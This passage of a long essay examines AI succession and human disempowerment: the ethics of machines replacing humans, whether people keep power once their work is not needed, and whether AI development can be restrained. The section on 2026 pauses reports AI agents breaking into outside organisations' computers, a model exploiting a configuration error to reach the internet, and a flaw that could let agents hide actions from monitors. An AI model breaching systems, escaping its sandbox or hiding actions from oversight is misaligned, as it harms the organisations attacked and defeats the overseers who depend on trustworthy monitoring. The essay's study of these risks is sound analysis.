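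Williams's aliens closely resemble a friendly superintelligence. He imagines them concluding, after careful study, that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who had agreed to judge everything by principles that any rational being could share might have no grounds for refusing. Williams writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

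According to Grau's defense of Williams, *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), the philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Williams grants that group loyalty has often come with lies and violence. His argument also leaves open how far loyalty may go. A father may save his own child from a fire before a stranger's, but he may not burn down the stranger's house to keep his child warm. If machines turned out to be conscious, loyalty might entitle people to refuse to be replaced by them, but not to treat them however they liked.

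Moravec has a cleverer reply, which accepts the value of loyalty but argues that machines deserve it too. If machines are humanity's children, people should be glad when they do better than their parents. Parents love adopted children, so shared DNA isn't required. But parents don't normally expect their children to take over from everyone else's. *Why I am not a successionist* uses the family comparison to argue against succession. Its author would not sterilise or kill family members so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and sees no reason to feel differently about humanity.

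Loyalty shows at most that people can reasonably refuse a machine future that would be better by some impartial measure, not that a machine future would be worse. It also won't persuade someone like Sutton, who doesn't share the feeling. And it is less useful against slow change, since people may disagree about who counts as human after centuries of implants and genetic alteration. Vox firmly opposes succession but concedes that nobody can expect humans to look the same in a million years.

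### Replacement without consent

Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. If so, they would be like a woman who tries to leave a machine her neighbours' property as well as her own. Succession would then wrong people even if the machines were conscious and had wonderful lives, just as a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to save five others with his organs commits murder, even though more people may survive.

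Sutton's comparison with children is a partial answer. No generation asks permission before raising the next, and old people cannot veto the world that the young will build. But the young do not usually take away old people's votes and property while the old are still alive, and parents have some influence on what their children become. Developers who released a machine able to take control of everything would be deciding for billions of other people's families as well as their own.

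The complaint would be weaker if replacement were voluntary. Suppose that over several centuries people freely chose to have fewer children and leave their property to machines they loved and admired. Nobody would have used force, and the last humans could die content. Someone loyal to humanity might grieve, but it would be hard to say who had been wronged. But people's consent would count for little if they stopped having children because machines had taken their incomes or made housing unaffordable.

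Sutton also says he opposes fear-driven central control of AI and favours "decentralized cooperation". BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* explains this as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. People might have nothing left to offer in such cooperation once machines did everything better, although it sounds much kinder than replacement.

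Most successionists would presumably not welcome just any machine that won. Faggella's word "worthy" implies that some successors would be unworthy, and a commercial or military race selects for power, not for rich experience or kindness. Kulveit accuses successionists of sliding from the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the bolder claim that the forms now likely are good. He would rather people became wiser, individually and together, before making any decision about a handover. Some of Faggella's guests also look for something other than replacement. In the interview *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher says the proper successor is a civilisation made wiser with AI's help. In the interview *Scott Aaronson*, the computer scientist hopes for an AGI that develops human values without replacing them.

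## Do people keep power when their work is not needed?

According to the disempowerment argument, governments and companies treat people well largely because they need people's work. If they have other strong enough reasons to treat people well, people could still run their own affairs even if machines did all the work. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that this is doubtful, because people whose work had no value would have to rely on their rulers' kindness or their own collective strength, and they couldn't count on either.

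People can be needed and still have no power. American cotton planters depended on slaves, who had none. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and cannot vote, while the citizens, a small minority, get generous benefits and secure government jobs. Workers gain power from being needed when they can refuse to work, so they must be free to strike, organise or leave. It is harder to say whether people can have power without being needed.

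### Governments that live on oil

An oil-rich government can pay its bills without taxing its citizens' work, which makes it the closest existing parallel to a government with an automated economy. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil keeps dictators in power.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. It found at least limited support for three explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. Oil money also pays for stronger security forces. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy.

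Rulers of oil states keep taxes low and hand out favours, which suggests that they still worry about their citizens, since a ruler with nothing to fear from the public would not need to win its acceptance. These states also still depend on human police, so their citizens have more leverage than people would have in a fully automated state.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the link between oil and dictatorship in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing different countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. They followed each country over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found no tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited politically or seen no effect.

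Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often, and five times as often when the threshold was $500. Andersen and Ross also object that nobody can tell how oil affected 53 countries without comparing them with countries that had none. The oil states became slightly more democratic, but the others made much more progress.

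Andersen and Ross think the effect appeared when governments began to receive the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, just as prices soared. If this explanation is right, oil protects a dictator only when its profits reach the state. The profits of strong AI might go to private companies instead. A government that funded itself by taxing those companies would depend less on its citizens, but it would depend on the companies.

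Some researchers still doubt that oil has much effect on democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on democracy, civil liberties or political rights. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Russia would probably be somewhat more democratic without oil and gas, but changes in its oil and gas wealth explain very little of its political changes since 1985.

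But most of the evidence favours Ross. His later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015), cites an analysis that combined 29 studies and found that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. The review also disputes the idea that bad government leads countries to rely on oil. Oil companies avoid unstable and undemocratic countries, so those countries tend to find and pump less oil than they otherwise would.

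The evidence on countries that were already democracies is mixed. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no effect. A few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and endangers weaker ones. Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and gave women the vote in 1913, more than fifty years before it found oil. Its governments save the oil revenue in a fund and spend only a small share of the fund each year. Voters there have kept control of a huge income they did not earn. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and most of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so Norway's example does not show whether voters would keep control if the state needed nothing from them.

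Brazilian towns that received royalties from oil, most of it offshore, are a less encouraging example. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), by Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels, found that town governments reported spending much more on public services, but residents saw far less improvement than the spending should have bought. The towns held elections throughout, so voting did not ensure that residents benefited from money they had not paid in tax.

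### How ordinary people got the vote

Researchers disagree about why elites ever shared power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Workers in crowded cities could threaten a revolution, but only now and then. Elites could have broken a promise to give them a bigger share of the country's wealth once the danger passed, but the vote was much harder to take back.

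Other researchers emphasise war, because governments that needed mass armies had to offer their soldiers something in return. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 or over, and to 19- and 20-year-olds who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 during the Vietnam War, after a long campaign with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such war, and French women, who worked in munitions factories throughout the First World War, did not get the vote until 1944.

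Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) explains why elites might extend the vote without being threatened. Politicians with a small electorate could win by doing favours for a few voters, but with a large one they had to offer things that benefited everyone, such as clean water in the growing cities. Many members of the British elite wanted those things too, so they supported extending the vote.

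Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen compared these theories in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each European government felt between 1820 and 1938. They found strong support for the theory that fear of revolution led to wider voting rights, some evidence that war did too, and limited support for the alternatives.

If they are right, people won the vote mainly because they were dangerous and less because they were useful. The disempowerment argument has a slightly different premise. People without jobs can still riot, so they would lose this kind of leverage only when machines could control a crowd.

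Keeping the vote may also be easier than winning it. A government that wanted to abolish elections would need judges, officials and soldiers to cooperate, at least until machines could replace them.

### Pensioners and owners of capital

Pensioners have a lot of political influence although most of them no longer work. Since the early 2010s, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by price inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest, and they have suspended the promise only once. Pensioners have this influence because they vote in large numbers, and because younger voters have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. Both reasons would remain if machines did everyone's work, so a group can influence a government without economic leverage.

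But pensioners live among people who do work. A government that stopped paying pensions would face strikes by the pensioners' children and might lose the loyalty of its police. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose these allies. So they are good evidence that one group can be safe without being needed, but weaker evidence that everyone could be.

Owners of capital also have influence because they can refuse to invest or can move their money abroad. But they still need other people to respect their property. Alexis de Tocqueville argued that the French came to hate their nobles before the Revolution because the nobles had kept their privileges after they stopped governing. People who owned shares in machines but did nothing useful might find their property just as hard to defend.

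### Could people live on capital or redistribution?

Many economists would reply that people need an income, not necessarily a job. In the earlier example, where a country's output rises twentyfold, a public fund that owned a tenth of the capital and shared out the proceeds would pay people 190, more than three times their old wages of 60.

Shareholders have already done much better than people who have only their wages. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) cites figures showing that the S&P 500 share index has risen about 600% since roughly the start of the century, while workers' earnings have risen 12.5% after inflation. The comparison exaggerates the gap because only the earnings figure is adjusted for inflation, but the gap is still very large.

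People who owned little capital when their wages disappeared would not be able to live on capital income. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own around nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Even people who do own shares might lose influence. As an invented example, if capital earns 20% a year and the biggest owners reinvest everything, a family that spends half its returns sees its wealth grow by only 10% a year. After 20 years the family is nearly seven times as rich, but its wealth relative to that of the biggest owners has fallen by more than four-fifths, so it has much less influence over the economy.

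In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that if machines raise total output, the winners could in principle compensate every loser and still be better off. Taxes can discourage investment, so they looked for gains that a government could tax with little harm, such as windfalls that owners receive through luck. A government could also shorten patents so that the benefits of an invention spread sooner.

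Redistribution would fail if owners could move their profits beyond the reach of tax, and a poor country with no AI companies might have no such profits to tax. It would also fail if the government stopped caring what the people who lost out thought. A public fund would not remove that danger, since the Brazilian towns show that money held by a government doesn't always reach the public.

### Would a stronger party leave people a share?

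People might get a share even from someone who cared nothing for them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026), the economist Henry Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants people's zinc to make paperclips. He then removes people's protections one at a time:

- If people can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the machine buys the zinc.
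- If the machine is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival's territory, so it takes less to keep them from leaving.
- If it has no rivals, it taxes people instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much next year.
- If it has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough for themselves until the machine pays in advance for more.

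In the third case, let *S* be what the machine gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year from people who have little reason to produce, and *T* what it gets each year from a tax. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much the machine values next year's zinc compared with this year's. It taxes people if

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, the machine chooses to tax when δ is at least 40/80, or 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it does not have to die. He concludes that the worst outcome requires a machine that cares little about the future and that people can neither punish nor escape.

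The argument depends heavily on *s* being small. A strong AI with good robots could run the zinc mine itself, so it could drive people out without losing any output. If *s* is 60, the same as *T*, then δ must be at least 40/40, or 1. No machine in the model is that patient, so taking everything is always better for the machine.

Thompson answers that a superintelligence would have better things to do than mine zinc, so it would leave the work to people even if it could do it better. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a lawyer who types quickly may still hire a typist. The argument holds as long as the machine's time is scarce. If the machine could cheaply build another machine for the mine, people would have to produce more than the land and energy they used were worth to keep the work. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but many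 farmers stopped keeping them because their feed cost more than their work was worth. Payment in advance would fail for the same reason, since people cannot bargain by withholding something the machine can make for itself.

Even where the argument succeeds, it gives the machine more reason to protect people's output than their power. Thompson describes the machine as a "rational autocrat" once people cannot escape, and he accepts that the same incentives could make it a rational slave-owner. A human ruler with obedient machines would face the same incentives.

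### Will people stop being needed at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will stay in control for decades because they will still be needed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

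Narayanan and Kapoor also expect jobs to change more than disappear. When machines took over heavy lifting, people began to operate the machines. Similarly, they think more and more jobs will consist of instructing and supervising AI. They doubt competition will force companies to give up this control, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Uber sold its self-driving business after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its permission to run driverless cars in California after another accident, while the more cautious Waymo is still operating.

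This is a strong reply to the prediction that people will lose power within a few years. Slow adoption would give voters time to pass laws while employers and governments still needed them. But supervision keeps people in control only if they can tell when the machine is wrong. In the earlier trial of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 did better alone than the doctors who consulted it. If a hospital saw similar results with real patients, it would have a reason to tell its doctors not to intervene.

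Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who think superintelligence may arrive soon. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AI existed, but that strong AI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. On this view, the slow spread of today's systems through the economy is good evidence about the next few years, but it cannot show what would happen once machines could do nearly everything.

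### What has happened to jobs and pay?

So far, American employment data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well, with one important exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4%.

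Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three fifths, so it is 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, as Drago and Laine predicted for the start of pyramid replacement. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

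AI may not have caused all of this. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that the gap shrinks after allowing for education and that some of the differences began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample contains few very small firms and leaves out any firm that opened or closed during the period, although adding those firms does not remove the gap. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other studies have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so it cannot explain a decline that started much earlier.

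Many people use AI without handing over their jobs to it. Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that close to half of American workers had adopted AI by 2025. Such surveys count a worker who asks a chatbot to improve an email as a user, so they are weak evidence of how many decisions firms have delegated to it.

The labour share has fallen further, but most of the fall came before modern AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures it by dividing workers' pay and benefits by the value of output in American businesses outside farming. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly stayed between about 54% and 57% since 2010. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Mother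 Jones had reported 52.8% in September, so the Bureau has presumably revised that figure upwards.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that workers' share of income fell 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation that year, while output per hour rose 2.1%. Workers became slightly better off but received a smaller share, as in the example of rising wages. However, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI. Mergers that reduce competition between employers could be another cause of the falling share.

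### Which measurements would settle the question?

Labour's share of income alone cannot show whether people are losing power. It has fallen since 1960, but in that time Black Americans in the South gained secure voting rights and older Americans gained public health insurance. Researchers would also have to measure whether governments and employers still respond to people whose work they need less.

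| What to measure | Evidence for the premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public services where taxes on work bring in less of the revenue | Services get worse even though the government is richer | Services stay as good or improve |
| Laws that cost large AI companies money | Legislatures pass fewer as these companies pay more of the taxes | Legislatures pass as many as before |
| Benefits for workers whom machines have replaced | Governments cut them once strikes are no longer a threat | Voters protect them, as they protect pensions |
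| Attempts to take decisions back from AI | Organisations try and fail | Organisations succeed at little cost |

Comparing places or firms that automate at different speeds would help, but as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, firms choose whether to adopt AI, so those that adopt it may already differ from those that don't. A sudden change that those affected did not choose, such as a new tax treaty that moves AI revenue from one country to another, would be more informative.

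Political scientists already have one way to measure influence. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with surveys of what Americans at different incomes wanted. It found that the wishes of average citizens made almost no difference to what the government did, once the wishes of affluent people and interest groups were taken into account. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans wanted the same thing on most issues, so average citizens often got their way anyway. Repeating the study every few years could show whether people in automated occupations got what they wanted less often than before, especially when the owners of the machines wanted something else.

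## Can development be stopped, slowed or redirected?

People who still have influence over their governments could use it to stop strong AI from being built, or to get a different kind of machine built instead. Barnett and colleagues think nobody can permanently prevent a technology that brings a quick and overwhelming advantage. The best way to check this is to examine technologies people have tried to hold back.

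### Five attempts at restraint

| | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Could others detect cheating? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small: a genetically related child for some infertile people | IVF, donated eggs or sperm, adoption | Rarely, without a DNA test | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth |
| Recombinant DNA research | Some months of work | Safer experiments | Partly, because the field was small | About seven months, then safety rules |
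| Biological weapons | A cheap weapon of mass destruction | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Poorly, because nobody inspected | Since 1969 in the United States; the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Nuclear weapons | Large: protection against stronger enemies | A nuclear-armed ally | Usually, but not always in time | Since 1970 for most countries; nine have the bomb |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries | Coal, gas, renewables | Easily | Decades in some countries, never worldwide |

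Human cloning was easy to give up. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has since shown that a cloned child exists. Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys in 2018, so biology is unlikely to be the only obstacle. But few people want a clone, so hardly anyone has tested the bans. Rules on gene editing, a related technique, did not stop a determined scientist. He Jiankui edited the genes of twin girls in China in 2018, and the world learned of it only after they were born.

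Biologists accepted a pause on recombinant DNA work, which joins genes from different organisms, partly because they expected it to be short. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments. The following February, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to let most of the work go ahead under safety rules, which still prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites this as evidence that scientists may agree to limit their own research. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) claims that everyone observed the moratorium, but this is hard to verify because nobody inspected the laboratories.

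The international ban on biological weapons shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspectors. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons and had reason to fear that cheap germ weapons would help poorer enemies. The ban took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it while secretly enlarging its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

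Restraint over nuclear weapons has worked better than many people expected. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state actor having the bomb. One likely reason it gives is that nuclear weapons needed infrastructure as well as knowledge. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, and inspectors can visit them.

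The great powers, however, did not restrain themselves. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Americans would have kept their own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb three years later. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers have drawn the lesson that rivals in AI will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. The treaty that did succeed, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, took effect in 1970 and let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while asking the rest to do without. A similar treaty on strong AI might reduce the number of countries that had it, but it would leave everyone else at their mercy.

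Nuclear power has been held back mostly by regulation and public opposition. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. When companies began building fewer plants, they learned less about how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive and fewer customers wanted it. A government that limits the use of a technology can therefore slow its development too.

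AI Impacts doubts that its own example, nuclear power, applies well to AI. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which electricity companies can't sell, so they gave up less than society did by forgoing it. But AI companies expect to keep a large share of the money their machines bring in.

### What the record can and cannot support

In none of these cases did rival great powers give up a technology that each thought would be decisive. Cloning offered no decisive advantage, biological weapons had a substitute, and the superpowers raced to build nuclear weapons. The record is therefore consistent with Barnett and colleagues' claim about overwhelming advantages, but it contradicts the broader idea that people always build whatever is useful. It also shows that restraint can last for decades.

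Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because few remember the weapons that governments considered but never built. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Maas admits that it is often hard to tell whether a government stopped because it had moral doubts or because it decided that the project would not work or would cost too much. Only some of these motives would help hold back strong AI, which many people now expect to work.

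In one of his cases, hardly anyone in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Investors avoid a technology they think the law might take away from them, even if no official ever acts. This is the reverse of an AI race, in which each developer hurries because it believes that the others will.

### Which of these features does AI share?

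AI lacks most of the features that made restraint easier. Maas finds that governments and companies abandoned a technology more readily when it needed years of work before it made any money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Several companies are competing to develop AI, and they sell products at every stage. Thousands of researchers have already built their careers on AI, which many biologists had not yet done with recombinant DNA in 1974.

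A taboo among scientists can also collapse quickly. For years, climate scientists avoided even studying geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Still, nobody has deployed the technology on a large scale, although it might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

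Software is easy to copy and hard to detect. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI to cryptography, because both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware and have many legitimate uses. The United States once restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Programmers shared it online anyway, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The comparison fits a finished model whose weights are public, but it fits the training of a leading model less well, because training takes an enormous data centre and so has more in common with enriching uranium.

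Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is for just by looking at it, as they can with a half-built nuclear power station. AI Impacts points out that a company training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need access to the computers or their records, and companies would have reason to fear that the inspectors would leak their secrets.

The amount of restraint needed depends on the danger. A country that builds half as many nuclear power stations produces about half as much nuclear waste. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as good as that on nuclear power would not be enough. But this warning applies mainly to a machine that could seize control, or whose owner could use it to do so. If people lose power gradually instead, the harm grows with the number of jobs and decisions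 they hand over. Partial restraint, such as keeping people in the courts, police and army, would then be worthwhile.

### Letters, pauses and accords in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement did not set out how governments should enforce a ban. The ban would also not have covered strong AI that fell short of superintelligence, although several of the arguments about losing power apply to such AI too.

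A few months later, in February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its rewritten policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Developers in the invented example of A and B behave the same way, because holding back alone is their worst choice. The change also shows that a company's promise to pause is worth little if the company can rewrite it.

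The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. That month, OpenAI's agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

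OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed before resuming on 1 October. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

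These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly and survive, but they are poor evidence that companies would stop for longer. Each company was repairing its own security and decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. Neither paused to give citizens time to prepare for AI that works as intended. A company may also hope to make up 11 lost days, but it could not make up five years.

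In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for something closer to a joint slowdown. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Coordinating the pace would be harder, partly because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

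On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and does not limit what the companies may build. An auditor could usefully tell the public whether a company follows its own rules, but a company can follow its rules and still automate everyone's work.

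### What the United States and China have agreed

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The deal also includes a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American side also wanted to compare methods of testing advanced models. None of this would slow AI development in either country, but governments that want to check an agreement later will need shared tests and officials who know one another.

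Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on both countries to make sure AI "remains under human control".

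VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it will work. Compliance would be hard to check, because an officer who presses a button looks the same whether or not he has thought about the machine's recommendation. In a military version of Kaczynski's drift argument, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must remain human.

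Unlike any of these measures, an agreed limit would bind at least the main rivals, define what they may not build, let each of them check on the others, and penalize cheating. By late November 2026 there was no such agreement on developing AI, and VOA reports that President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of machines a thousand times smarter than themselves.

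Positions like Trump's can change. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most of them fail. The Baruch Plan, for example, came less than a year after Hiroshima. A serious accident with AI might create a similar opportunity, but a gradual loss of human power might not.

### Why chips could make limits enforceable

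Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. The draft treaty against premature superintelligence relies on this concentration. Governments could record each chip as it left the factory, require its owner to report where it was, and inspect the largest data centres, which would be much easier than watching every programmer.

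In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes banning the use of more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model and limiting how fast a finished system may run. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, reaching the training limit in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would need about 400 megawatts, as much as a sizeable power station produces, so the operation would be hard to hide from inspectors.

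Better algorithms would make a limit on computing harder to enforce every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. (Besiroglu and Erdil later helped found Mechanize.) Four years at that rate is six halvings, so a model that once needed 290,000 chips would need about 4,500, drawing about 6 megawatts. Thousands of ordinary buildings each use that much power. To have the same effect, the limit would have to fall by more than 98% in those four years, and it would then start to catch many harmless uses.

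Progress might also jump suddenly. The draft treaty points out that people learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. It would therefore restrict some research as well as chips. Research is harder to police than chips because ideas can be sent by email, and many scientists would see this restriction as censorship.

Developers could also evade controls by using chips they do not own. The treaty's drafters consider a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The United States already faces a version of this problem. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations can rent in foreign data centres.

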